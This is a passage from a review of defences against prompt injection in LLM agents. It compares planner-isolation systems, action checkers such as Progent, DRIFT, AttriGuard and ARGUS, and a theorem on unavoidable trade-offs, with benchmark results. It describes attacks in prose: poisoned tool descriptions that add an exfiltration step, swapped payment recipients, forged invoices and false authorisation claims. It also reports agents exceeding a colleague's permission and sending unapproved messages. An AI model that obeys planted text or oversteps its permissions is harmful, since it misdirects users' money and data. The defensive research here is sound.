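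Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more such agents is vulnerable to it if one of the agents' tools returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, separates each message into instructions and variables. The receiving planner sees only the instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

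How much useful work is lost depends heavily on the planner. On AssetOpsBench, a test of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that with the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL stopped every attack on AgentDojo but cut benign task success from 63.5% to 30.0%. Most of the failures Peters-Gill and colleagues examined came from committing to a program before seeing any data, which is a particular problem for open-ended tasks.

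### Three variations

*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that hides even the list of installed apps from the planner. Given a request to summarise a document, the planner invents two abstract apps, a document loader and a text summariser, and writes a program that uses them. A second stage matches each abstract app to the installed ones, judging every possible pair separately. The system then checks that the finished plan doesn't send private data to an app without clearance for it.

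The separate matching counters an attack that worked on IsolateGPT, an earlier system. The user wanted taxi fares, but one company's app description contained an instruction to leave out a rival, so the user saw only the attacker's fare. In ACE, an app's description does not affect whether its rivals match.

When ACE was tested on 1,054 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted commands, no attacker's app ran. The security score is based only on whether the attacker's app ran, so ACE would still get a perfect score if the right app returned a false fare. With the best combination of models, ACE chose and successfully ran the right app for 75.2% of requests.

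*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is less strict. Its planner draws a graph in which each node is a tool call and each arrow shows that one call needs another's result. The planner marks any argument whose value isn't available yet, and the agent fills it in later. During execution, the agent may add calls that only read information, but none that change anything. This restores some flexibility, though reading isn't always harmless, because a request for a web page can carry private data in the address.

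The graph provides little protection when the attacker wants the agent to use a tool that the plan already contains. If the user asks for a payment, a planted command only needs to change the recipient. To counter this, IPIGuard tells the agent to propose a new call in response to any instruction it finds in a tool result, then reports that call as done without running it. The agent is then more likely to fill in the real payment correctly, because the planted instruction appears to have been dealt with.

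In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, IPIGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 13.2% to 0.7%, while task success without an attack fell only from 68.0% to 67.0%. The strongest of the four attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time without the fake calls and 0.6% with them. The fake calls work only against planted commands. They don't help against a false claim about how much the user owes, because it contains no instruction for the agent to pretend to carry out.

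AgentSys, Wen and colleagues' own system, lets the main agent plan as it goes but restricts what it reads. Before each tool call, the main agent declares which fields it needs, such as a name and an email address, and the type of each. A short-lived worker agent reads the raw result and returns only those fields. If the worker proposes an action with outside effects, a validator checks the proposal against the user's request and the record of earlier calls, without seeing any tool results.

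In an ordinary agent, planted text stays in the prompt for the rest of the task, and AgentSys is designed to address this. Wen and colleagues found that in undefended tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the planted text arrived in the first round and 15.4% when it arrived in the second. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys reduced overall attack success from 30.7% to 0.8%, while benign task success rose from 63.5% to 64.4%. Most of the protection came from separating the memory, since attack success was only 2.2% without the validator and the filter that cleans suspicious results.

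AgentSys doesn't provide CaMeL's guarantee, because the main agent still reads the returned values and can change its plan in response. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a field meant to hold a name can also hold an attacker's text.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

All of these planners except ACE's read descriptions of the available tools before they plan. *Les Dissonances* showed how a malicious tool's description can get the tool included in a plan. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a subtler attack, in which one tool's description changes how the agent uses other tools, even though the agent never calls the poisoned tool.

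In their example, a user asks the agent to transfer money between two accounts. The description of one tool requires the agent to verify the user's identity before any financial operation. The agent also has access to a tool for backing up account information, which it doesn't need. A false security requirement in that tool's description leads the planner to add a step that emails the account details to the attacker. The agent then uses three genuine tools to verify the user, send the email and make the transfer.

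An attacker could do this by offering a harmless-looking tool, such as a weather service, through an outside server of the kind that many agents now load tools from. Fixing the plan early doesn't prevent this, and CaMeL's labels might not either, since the attacker's address would appear in the program itself, which the interpreter treats as trusted. Shi and colleagues didn't test CaMeL, so this is an inference from its design.

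They did test five other defences on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the planner and about 40% of the tools poisoned. Repeating the user's request after each tool result did not reduce attack success, which was 39% without it and 43% with it. The most effective of the five, a filter that hides tools irrelevant to the task, cut attack success from 42% to 10% but also lowered benign task success from 78% to 69%.

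Shi and colleagues' own defence, Tool-Guard, uses what they call isolated planning. It divides the tools into two lists, one of which starts empty, and has the planner propose a next action for each list separately. Before the agent acts, a language model checks whether the proposed tool fits the task and whether its arguments come from the request or from earlier results. If the proposal fails, Tool-Guard moves the tool to the other list and plans again.

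In the bank example, the email tool would fail the check and be moved. The planner would then consider it without seeing the description of the backup tool, and would have no reason to send the email. The email tool would remain available for tasks that need it.

Tool-Guard reduced attack success from 43.3% (42 of 97 tasks) to 2.1% (2 tasks), while benign task success fell from 76.3% to 72.2%. When the researchers kept the checks but removed the separate lists, attack success was still 2.1%, but benign task success dropped to 55.7%. The checks evidently stop the attacks, while the separate lists let the agent finish its work after a check has failed.

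Two details in the paper's appendix weaken the case somewhat. The planning prompt shows the planner both lists together and tells it to choose from one, so the planner is less isolated than the main text describes. The prompt for checking arguments tells the model to accept any amount or recipient that appears in an earlier tool result. This is a reasonable defense against poisoned descriptions, but it would accept a false amount in a document.

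### What is guaranteed

Peters-Gill and colleagues define a control-flow plan as a program, written in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order, given the values they return. By their definition, a system has control-flow integrity if it always stays within such a plan and the plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions.

The definition assumes the request contains no untrusted text. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the initial prompt as one of the system's main gaps, along with manipulated outputs and side channels such as the time a program takes to run. A user who pastes text from a website into the request passes that text directly to the planner.

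Untrusted data can also determine which of the plan's existing branches runs. If a program pays an invoice when it is overdue and otherwise sets a reminder, a false due date can trigger the payment. Researchers call this branch steering. It matters more for agents that operate a computer through its screen, as in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), where the planner must write one program with loops and branches for whatever the screen might show. The system in that paper adds a redundancy check that aborts the run if it detects an attack.

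Most importantly, control-flow integrity does not cover the values passed to the tools. If the electricity bill contains a false amount or account number, the agent completes exactly the planned steps and pays the wrong sum or the wrong person. Only a policy on values can prevent this. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of such a policy in temporal logic, a notation for rules about sequences of events:

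AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every possible path". The rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount derives from untrusted text. CaMeLoT checks a CaMeL program against rules like this before any tool runs. If the program could break a rule, CaMeLoT sends the planner the offending path and prompts it to fix the program.

The rule would work well for the refund dispute if the system treats the platform's order record as trusted. The user said to take the amount from that record, so the planner can write a program that copies $899.99 directly from it into the refund. The buyer's evidence then can't affect the amount, whichever of the six beliefs it targets. This is a strong argument for planning first, because the agent doesn't need to recognise the false claim. But if the program instead gives the quarantined model both documents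 and asks it for the correct refund, the buyer's claims can influence the answer, and the rule has to block the payment.

The same rule would block every payment of the electricity bill, because the amount has to come from the bill. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a similar conflict in *The LLMbda Calculus* when they ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Some attacks succeeded when CaMeL ran without policies, but adding policies cut the share of tasks it completed by about half, to 37.5%. With its policies on, their own system, Randori, completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with policies and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks, so better-designed tracking can evidently recover much of the loss.

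They also found errors in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks labels. Suppose a program sets the recipient to Alice, then changes it to Bob if an email contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the recipient is still Alice and can keep a trusted label, although whoever wrote the email has determined the outcome. CaMeL can also leak information when a program fails and the planner tries again, because the error messages the planner receives may depend on untrusted data.

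Even perfect tracking would record only where a value came from. A forged electricity bill and a genuine one may both arrive by email and get the same label. A policy based on that label would either let the agent pay both or require it to ask the user before paying either.

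## The view that every action should be checked against its evidence

Researchers who favour checking actions accept that some tasks, such as paying the electricity bill, depend on what the agent reads. They let the agent read what it needs and revise its plan as it goes, but they check any consequential action, such as a payment, a message or a deletion, before the agent carries it out. Weng and colleagues describe this as giving outside text "conditional authority". For example, the agent can use the bill to decide how much to pay, but not to justify a second payment.

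*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for letting plans change. It compares fixed and flexible versions of the same defence. When a GPT-4o-mini agent followed a fixed plan written from the user's request alone, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 30.7% to 2.1%, but benign task success also fell, from 63.6% to 43.2%. When a validator could approve departures from the plan, benign task success recovered to 58.5%, while attack success rose only to 5.4%. Most of the difference in benign task success came from longer tasks, where success with the fixed plan dropped sharply once a task needed three or more tool calls.

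Checking actions also has a practical advantage over checking text. An agent may read many false sentences and act on none of them, so a checker that examines only actions has fewer items to check, and each is a call to a named tool with specific arguments.

### Lists of allowed calls

The simplest check is whether the task needs the tool. Tool Filter, a defence included with AgentDojo, has a language model read the request and choose the necessary tools, then withholds the rest. An agent asked only to summarise emails then has no payment tool that a planted command could trigger. In Li and colleagues' tests, an agent with Tool Filter also used fewer tokens than one with no defence, because it had fewer tool descriptions to read.

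Tool Filter does badly when the request doesn't reveal which tools the agent will need. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, found that it lowered benign task success from 78.4% to 72.2% with GPT-4o, but from 85.6% to 6.2% with Qwen3-Max. The filter also gives no protection when the attacker wants a tool that the task requires. The agent needs the payment tool to pay the electricity bill, so the filter would also allow a second payment to a stranger.

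*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) adds rules about arguments and lets the rules change during the task. In the paper's example, the user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. The list asks the agent to summarize the user's recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so a language model proposes new rules that allow the agent to read email and post to Slack. Once the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model restricts posting to that name. One of the recent messages contains a planted command to forward the inbox to an outsider, but no rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

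The language model that proposes these rules could itself be fooled. Progent therefore passes each proposal to an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. The solver checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones didn't. If so, the change needs approval, for instance from the user. Otherwise, it takes effect automatically. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of rule changes needed approval.

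*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that hostile tool results may lead the update mechanism to loosen those rules. The approval step reasonably answers the second objection if the approver is careful. However, Progent can also approve every expansion automatically, which removes that protection.

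Automatic narrowing can also block the correct action. Suppose the rules for the refund dispute initially allow a refund of any size, and the buyer's evidence wrongly convinces the language model that the right amount is $1,074.99. Restricting refunds to exactly that amount only removes permissions, so by Progent's logic it needs no approval. The new rule would allow the overpayment and block the correct refund.

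### A plan that can change

Before the agent reads any outside material, DRIFT's planner writes the shortest list of tool calls that should complete the task, along with a checklist for each call that states what its arguments must be or which earlier result they depend on. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, the checklist rules out a booking from London to New York, even though the booking tool is in the plan.

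When the agent departs from the list, DRIFT's validator sorts the unexpected call by how much harm it could do. It allows calls that only read information. For calls that change data or reach a third party, such as sending an email, a language model judges whether the call fits the user's original request. Approved calls join the plan. DRIFT asks the user about the others, and Li and colleagues counted these cases as refusals in their tests. The whole system, including the isolator that removes planted commands from tool results, reduced attack success to 1.4% and kept benign task success at 57.3%.

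As with IPIGuard, letting the agent read freely carries some risk. The bigger limitation is that the checklist can contain only what the request reveals. In the electricity bill example, the checklist can require the amount to come from the bill, but a false amount in the bill would meet that requirement.

### Repeating the decision without the pressure

Another way to check an action is to find out whether the agent would still choose it if the untrusted text were less persuasive. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, express this as the control effect of the text on a proposed tool call, c:

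CE_t(c) = log p_t(c) − log p_t⁽⁰⁾(c)

Here p_t(c) is the probability that the agent makes the call at step t after reading the original text, and p_t⁽⁰⁾(c) is the probability after reading an ideal version that keeps the facts but puts no pressure on the agent to act. A large difference means the call depends on the pressure.

Most commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard estimates the effect by having the agent make the same decision twice:

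1. A language model rewrites the untrusted text. It turns data formatted like a tool call into plain sentences, and turns instructions into third-person reports that the text contains an instruction. A stricter setting also weakens any reasons the text gives for acting.
2. The agent chooses its next action again, with the same record of past actions but the rewritten text.
3. AttriGuard blocks the original call if the second decision doesn't use the same tool. If the two calls match exactly, it runs the original. If only the arguments differ, a language model decides whether the original call is consistent with the user's request.

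The agent still works from the original text because the rewriting loses useful detail. When He and colleagues had it work only from the rewritten version, success on benign tasks fell from 70.6% to 61.8%.

AttriGuard stopped every standard attack on AgentDojo with all four models tested. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests with three other models, average attack success against AttriGuard ranged from 1.5% to 7.3%, and it wrongly intervened in 21% to 26% of benign tasks.

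AgentSentry, Zhang and colleagues' own system, tries to find and remove the passage responsible so the agent can carry on. After each tool result, it replays the agent's next decision without carrying out any action. Some replays keep the user's request, while others replace it with a question about whether the text is meant to control the agent. AgentSentry cuts out any controlling passages found this way and replays the decision again. If the agent no longer chooses the pending action, AgentSentry intervenes. It also looks for a gradual shift over three successive tool results.

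In one run, an agent was arranging a lunch, and a calendar entry contained a planted command to forward the user's unread email. The agent's first two proposed actions, looking up a contact and creating the event, were the same with and without the command. It proposed the third, reading the unread email, only when the command was present. AgentSentry blocked that call, and the agent finished arranging the lunch. On one set of attacked tasks, the agent completed 92.3% with AgentSentry, but only 55.4% with a version that stopped when it detected an attack.

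None of 949 standard attacks succeeded against AgentSentry on any of the three models. On longer tasks, where attacks were delayed, stored in memory or spread over several documents, 11 of 96 succeeded.

AttriGuard and AgentSentry both look for text that pushes the agent towards an action, but a false fact can mislead the agent without doing that. AttriGuard's rewriting deliberately preserves facts, so the buyer's invented $175 repair allowance would still be there for the second decision and could produce the same overpayment. Zhang and colleagues found this weakness in their own system, AgentSentry. Of the attacks they tailored to it, 19 worked on an undefended agent, and only two of those also got past the defence. In both, the planted text supplied a false recipient as an ordinary detail. They acknowledge that replaying a decision can't determine whether a plausible value is true.

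### Tracing each argument to its source

To catch a false recipient, a checker needs the argument's provenance, a record of where its value came from. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes AuthGraph, which compares where each value came from with where it should have come from.

In an example of how AuthGraph works, a user asks an agent to read a conference invitation, book a flight and a hotel, and add the trip to a calendar. A planner given only the request and the list of tools produces a graph of the expected calls and the permitted source of each sensitive argument. The flight code, for instance, must come from the flight search. A second graph records what the agent does. An attacker has planted a fake flight code in a hotel listing, and the agent tries to book it. The booking tool is in the plan and the code looks normal, but AuthGraph searches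 the flight results, doesn't find the code there, and blocks the booking.

If the task depends on what the agent finds, the planner can mark a step where it will extend the plan, using only tools it listed beforehand. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, AuthGraph reduced attack success from 40% to 1% and benign task success from 79% to 76%. Without the check on sources, attack success was 18%. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, AuthGraph reduced attack success from 39% to 2% and benign task success from 53% to 51%.

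This addresses the question of authority much more directly than a list of tools does. In the refund dispute, the planner could name the order record as the only permitted source for the amount, which would rule out the buyer's figure.

However, the published prompts leave some doubt about how AuthGraph would handle that case. Agents often calculate or paraphrase a value, so when an exact search fails, AuthGraph asks a language model to check the value. The prompt instructs this model to approve the value unless it can quote a planted instruction to use it, and not to count an untraceable value as evidence of an attack. Taken literally, the prompt would lead the model to approve the fake flight code too, since the flight results contain no such instruction. Wang and colleagues present the code as one that AuthGraph blocks, so either the prompt or the example is incomplete.

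### How ARGUS checks a payment

ARGUS, which Weng and colleagues introduced in May 2026, traces arguments to passages within a document and then tests whether trustworthy evidence is enough to justify the action. It works in five steps:

1. *Record influences.* ARGUS keeps a graph of everything the agent reads and does. Arrows run from the material the agent has read to the action it chooses, and from each action to the result it returns. The graph begins with the system prompt and the user's request, which ARGUS treats as benign. A language model also extracts three limits from the request, which describe the task but leave open whatever the user left open.
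2. *Label passages.* When new text arrives, a language model divides it into passages, called spans, and labels each one benign or anomalous. It marks a span anomalous if it conflicts with the task. If it is unsure, it follows the arrows backwards to see whether earlier benign material supports the span. For example, a claim that company policy requires something is anomalous unless the agent has retrieved the policy as part of the task and the policy supports the claim.
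3. *Trace arguments.* When the agent proposes an action that would change something, another model call finds the spans that support each argument. The match need not be literal. If a bill gives the balance as the January charge plus a late fee, ARGUS can trace the total to that sentence and the two amounts.
4. *Test the benign evidence alone.* If any argument depends on an anomalous span, or ARGUS can't trace it, a checker sets the anomalous spans aside and determines whether the benign ones support the action by themselves. This prevents ARGUS from blocking a correct payment just because an attacker has repeated the correct amount.
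5. *Apply the limits.* A final check blocks actions that go beyond the user's task, even when the evidence supports their arguments.

The rule for releasing an action, a, can be written as

release(a) ⇔ (G(a) ∨ E(a, S_b)) ∧ I(a)

G(a) means that every argument of the action a traces to benign spans. E(a, S_b) means that the benign spans, S_b, alone support the action, and I(a) means that the action stays within the limits.

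Suppose an attacker adds a note to the electricity bill that claims a service charge is also due and gives a different account for it. The agent reads the bill and proposes two payments:

| Step | Payment of the bill | Payment of the "service charge" |
|---|---|---|
| Label passages | The amount and account are benign, because the request led the agent to look for them | The claim is anomalous, because nothing the agent has read supports it |
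| Trace arguments | Both arguments lead to benign spans | The account leads to the anomalous claim |
| Test the benign evidence alone | Not needed | The rest of the bill gives no reason to pay this account |
| Apply the limits | Within the task | Also within the task, because it still looks like part of paying the bill |
| Result | ARGUS releases the payment | ARGUS blocks the payment and returns a hint about what to verify |

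Tool Filter would allow both payments because they use the same tool. The limits don't block the second payment either, so ARGUS has to detect that the service charge has no supporting evidence.

ARGUS leaves passages labeled anomalous visible to the agent but doesn't accept them as grounds for action. It keeps them visible because Weng and colleagues found in early experiments that deleting them all made agents worse at their tasks, since many were harmless. Outside text can still change what the agent does. In one run, a landlord's notice determined which details the agent should update, and ARGUS allowed the update because the user's request depended on the notice.

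### What the AgentLure tests found

The eight kinds of attack in AgentLure, Weng and colleagues' benchmark of context-dependent tasks, are:

- leading the agent to an unsuitable tool
- supplying a false argument for the right tool
- inventing a condition, so that the agent takes the wrong branch
- supplying false evidence or criteria for a choice
- storing harmful content in memory for a later task
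- passing misleading instructions in a message from one agent to another
- hiding a harmful step in an installed skill, a packaged set of instructions for the agent
- altering a workflow so that the attacker's preferred action seems to belong in it

Four people who each used agents for more than 20 hours a week wrote the 320 samples, with some help from AI tools. Two of the researchers then reviewed them and sent 23 back for redesign. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, Weng and colleagues obtained these results:

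| Defence | Attack success, all kinds | Attack success, most effective kind | Benign task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 55.0% | 92.5% |
| Sandwich | 18.8% | 47.5% | 75.0% |
| Tool Filter | 8.8% | 17.5% | 65.0% |
| ACE | 11.6% | 25.0% | 80.0% |
| DRIFT | 8.1% | 25.0% | 80.0% |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 7.5% | 87.5% |

ARGUS let through about 12 of the 320 attacks, compared with 92 without a defence. The benchmark has only 40 distinct tasks, so the fall in benign task success from 92.5% to 87.5% probably amounts to two tasks. One other defence, MELON, had a lower attack success rate of 1.6%, but its benign task success was only 65.0%. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request masked and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs.

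These results are strong, though the same team designed both ARGUS and the benchmark. ARGUS also reduced attack success from 38.1% to 5.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark the team didn't design.

An agent can resist an attack and still fail to complete the user's task. Under attack, agents with ARGUS completed the user's task in 34.1% of runs, slightly fewer than the 38.4% without a defence. So in at least 62% of the attacked runs with ARGUS, the attack failed but the agent didn't complete the user's task either. The hints are meant to help the agent recover, but these figures suggest they don't often do so.

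### When the checker reads the same evidence

The obvious objection to ARGUS is that it uses a language model to judge text that may already have misled one. In the main tests, GPT-4o-mini was both the agent and the checker. ARGUS also depends on its labels for nearly all of its protection. When Weng and colleagues treated every observation as a single benign span, attack success rose from 3.8% to 25.0%, close to the rate with no defence, and attacks that invented a condition succeeded 47.5% of the time. Removing any one of the later checks raised attack success only to between 7.5% and 11.2%.

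Weng and colleagues reply that earlier work supports using the same model in both roles, but their own results are a better argument. The model that accepted 92 attacks as an agent stopped most of them as a checker, probably because it had a narrower question to answer and did not also have to complete the task.

He and colleagues found something similar when they attacked AttriGuard with full knowledge of how it worked. Some planted texts were designed to stop the defence from rewriting them, but none succeeded, which He and colleagues attribute to the short, specialised prompts that AttriGuard's components receive. The successful attacks all aimed to make the agent open a particular website. The planted text offered the site as a source of further information, so visiting it seemed a reasonable part of the task. The checker made a plausible misjudgement without having been taken over by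 the attacker.

Asking a narrower question doesn't help when the evidence is false but consistent. In one of Weng and colleagues' own tests, the attacker forged a whole invoice, so the attacker's account was the only one the agent could find. The request called for using the invoice, which in turn supported the payment, so ARGUS allowed it.

Weng et al. call this a failure of "carrier integrity", meaning that the document was false, and argue that checking actions alone can't solve it. They recommend adding signed records, checks on who issued a document, and comparisons between records. He et al. likewise acknowledge that their method can't establish whether a document is authentic when the user has let that document determine the action, and they left such cases out of their tests.

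Wang and colleagues go further and argue that these cases aren't security violations. If a user asks the agent to invite Alice to a project and says that her details are in a certain file, the user has chosen to trust the file. An agent that uses the address in the file has done what it was authorised to do, even if an attacker has changed it. Requiring the user to supply the address would prevent the attack, but users who didn't know the address couldn't use the agent for this task. About 40% of the tasks in their AgentDyn tests delegated trust in this way, although only 2 of 60 samples led to an attack that AuthGraph missed. They excluded those two from the reported results.

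The reply is fair for the forged invoice. A human clerk with no other record would probably pay it too, and requiring a signature from the electricity company would expose the forgery. The reply is less convincing for the refund dispute. The buyer's evidence really came from the buyer, so a signature would only confirm who made the false claim. The agent has access to the order record that refutes the claim, but the checker has to rank that record above the buyer's account. ARGUS labels text as benign or anomalous and has no separate ranking of sources. If the user names the order record as the source of the amount, the limits drawn from the request can include that, but if the user just asks the agent to sort out the dispute, a language model has to work out which document should take precedence.

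## The view that no rule can separate every attack from honest information

The forged invoice that ARGUS accepted could have passed for a real one, and the agent had nothing to compare it with. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues from cases like this that whether an action is appropriate depends on its context, and that an attacker can supply a false context in which a harmful action looks right. A defender who rejects every claim that might be false will also reject some that are true. The paper concludes that a fully autonomous agent will always face a trade-off between doing too much and doing too little, but not that defences are futile.

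The paper's opening example is an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. Training an agent to ignore commands doesn't help with the claim of approval, and an agent that let no outside text influence its actions would disregard real approvals as well as false ones.

### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian borrow their framework from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who proposed contextual integrity in 2004 as a theory of privacy. It holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting. For example, a patient's diagnosis can properly go to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Each norm has five parameters. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend these from disclosures to actions in general, by treating an action as a flow from whoever requested it, through the agent, to whoever it affects.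 For the refund email, the parameters are roughly these:

| Parameter | Question | Answer for the refund email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request? | The employee named in the email, if they really wrote it |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The holder of the account that the refund goes to |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The company, which pays |
| Information type | What kind of action or data is involved? | A payment for travel costs |
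| Transmission principle | What authorises it? | The department head's approval, if there was one |

An attacker needs only one false value that would make the action appropriate if it were true, which here is the department head's approval. Everyone may agree that the department head has the authority to approve the action, but the agent's only evidence of the approval is the email itself.

Getting all five parameters right isn't always enough, because norms have exceptions. Nissenbaum's theory allows for this by also considering the interests of the people affected, which an attacker can misrepresent. For example, an attacker might send an email that accurately identifies its sender and claims no approval, but falsely warns that an important client will leave unless the agent confirms a meeting. Confirming would serve the user if the warning were true.

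### Why the two errors add up to one

The paper's appendix turns this into a short theorem. Let w be the true state of the world and V the agent's means of verifying claims, including its budget for doing so. When the agent has to decide, it observes

O_V(w) = (z_V(w), u_V(w))

where z_V(w) is the evidence it has verified and u_V(w) is everything else, including its memory and any claims it couldn't check. The agent's policy, π_V(o, a), is the probability that it carries out action a after observing o.

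Now take two states. In w⁺ the department head approved the refund, so paying it is appropriate. In w⁻ an attacker invented the approval, so paying it is not. If the two emails are identical and nothing the agent can verify differs between the states, then O_V(w⁺) = O_V(w⁻). The agent must therefore pay with the same probability, p, in both. Its chance of obeying the attacker is p, its chance of refusing the honest employee is 1 − p, and

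π_V(O_V(w⁻), a) + [1 − π_V(O_V(w⁺), a)] = p + (1 − p) = 1

Suppose p = 0.3. The agent then pays 30% of the false requests and refuses 70% of the genuine ones. A more cautious agent with p = 0.1 pays only 10% of the false requests but refuses 90% of the genuine ones. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or higher. An agent that always pays or always refuses gets one of the two cases wrong every time. Better training or a stricter prompt can change p, but neither can change the sum of the error rates.

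The theorem doesn't account for how often each state occurs, which matters a lot in practice. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 such emails are false. With p = 0.3, the agent would pay about 3 false requests and refuse about 693 genuine ones. If it paid every request, it would pay all 10 false ones and refuse no genuine ones. A company might reasonably pay every request for taxi fares but refuse all unverified requests for large sums.

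### What the theorem leaves open

The proof is a few lines long and depends almost entirely on the assumption that such a pair of states exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they haven't shown that one exists in any particular deployment. Whether it does depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker can control and which norm applies. The theorem also takes the norm as given, although people may disagree about what is appropriate.

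Verification can help an agent distinguish an attack from honest information that would otherwise look the same. In the refund dispute, the order record shows that the buyer's claim about the authorized total is false, but it doesn't show that the buyer lied about the damage. For the travel refund, the agent could ask the department head.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that attackers can invent an open-ended range of contexts, while each verification method covers only some of them. They prove that the trade-off persists under every available method if each one leaves at least one attack that it can't tell apart from honest information, but they again assume this condition. The assumption seems reasonable for a general assistant that reads email and acts on whatever it finds there, but it is much less obvious for an agent that can only issue refunds up to the amount in an order record.

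Siu and colleagues also hold that wording alone can't reveal an attack, but they think the authorization context can. They would check at every step who issued the command, whether the overall task is authorized, whether the action serves that task, and whether information is crossing a boundary it shouldn't. They argue that such contextual defences avoid a limit on the performance of classifiers that look only at content.

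The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the pessimistic argument applies when the evidence of authorization arrives through a channel the attacker can write to, as the approval in the refund email does. If the system knows who issued a command, for instance because the user typed it while logged in, it can tell the theorem's two states apart.

### Emails that differ by one clause

To test agents on context, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model write 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differ in only one clause, which in one version falsely claims that somebody has already authorised the assistant to reply and in the other merely mentions that an automated reply would be fine. Neither contains the kind of phrase that injection filters look for.

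They first gave all 8,400 emails to Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, two classifiers Meta built to detect prompt injections. They scored each classifier by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless email. Random guessing would score 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

These scores are not as bad as they look, because the researchers deliberately left out everything the classifiers were built to detect. A classifier given only the email also cannot determine whether the claimed authorisation is real. Still, the result shows that this kind of filter offers essentially no protection against a politely worded false claim.

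They then gave the emails to an assistant with a tool for sending email. Some users had asked only for a summary, so the assistant should not have replied. Others had asked it to send confirmations. The researchers compared Llama-3.3-70B with a version that had been through SecAlign's training against planted commands:

| Model | User's request | Replies sent, neutral clause | Replies sent, false authorisation |
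|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Summary only | 49.8% | 54.0% |
| SecAlign-70B | Summary only | 85.1% | 88.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Send confirmations | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign-70B | Send confirmations | 99.7% | 99.8% |

SecAlign made the assistant considerably worse at staying within the user's request. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have targeted only the typical form of an injection, or may have been based on the premise that an agent should never act on outside text, which conflicted with the assistant's instructions.

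However, the false authorisation raised the rate of unwanted replies by only about four percentage points for Llama and three for SecAlign, so most of those replies would have happened without it. The table is therefore weak evidence that false context deceives these models, though it is good evidence that they ignore the limits of a request.

The assistants' instructions may also have inflated the rates. The emails were written for an assistant that does only what its user explicitly asks, but the tested assistants could also consider ordinary communication norms and were told to send replies without asking whenever appropriate. Some replies counted as failures look defensible under those instructions.

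Neither model sent anything in response to 4,300 cruder injections written by people. But when the user had asked for a warning about suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%, so an agent that has learned to disregard planted text may also fail to report it.

### History and mixed requests

Two further experiments involved no deception. In the first, a user allowed an agent to handle a certain kind of request from a colleague, without listing what the permission excluded. The colleague later asked for a task outside that permission. These tasks ranged from ones of similar risk to destructive or deceptive ones. The 300 scenarios covered email, coding, project management and finance.

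Without earlier exchanges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the excessive request in 29.9% of scenarios, Gemini 3 Pro in 32.2% and GPT-5.4 in 36.2%. When the agent had first handled between one and ten legitimate requests, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%. The agents still carried out over 90% of legitimate requests, about as often as before, so the history hadn't simply made them reluctant to act.

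History seems to show an agent what a vague permission normally covers. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker who shapes the early exchanges might use this against the user by teaching the agent that the permission is broader than it is. They didn't test this.

In the second experiment, a colleague forwards an email from someone outside the organisation and makes two requests in the same message. The first is for something the agent is allowed to do, such as updating a tracker. The second is to send the outsider something the user hasn't approved, such as a commitment to a vendor. The agents sometimes applied the permission for the first request to the second and sent the unapproved message. Across 100 scenarios, GPT-5.2 did this in 65%, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%.

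When the user added a sentence saying that any external communication needed their approval, violations fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to 12% for GPT-5.2. This doesn't contradict the theorem, but the experiment isn't evidence for it either, because the agents already had the information they needed to tell the two requests apart. The same is true of the history experiment. Both experiments show ordinary misjudgements, which better models or clearer instructions can reduce.

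### The red-team test

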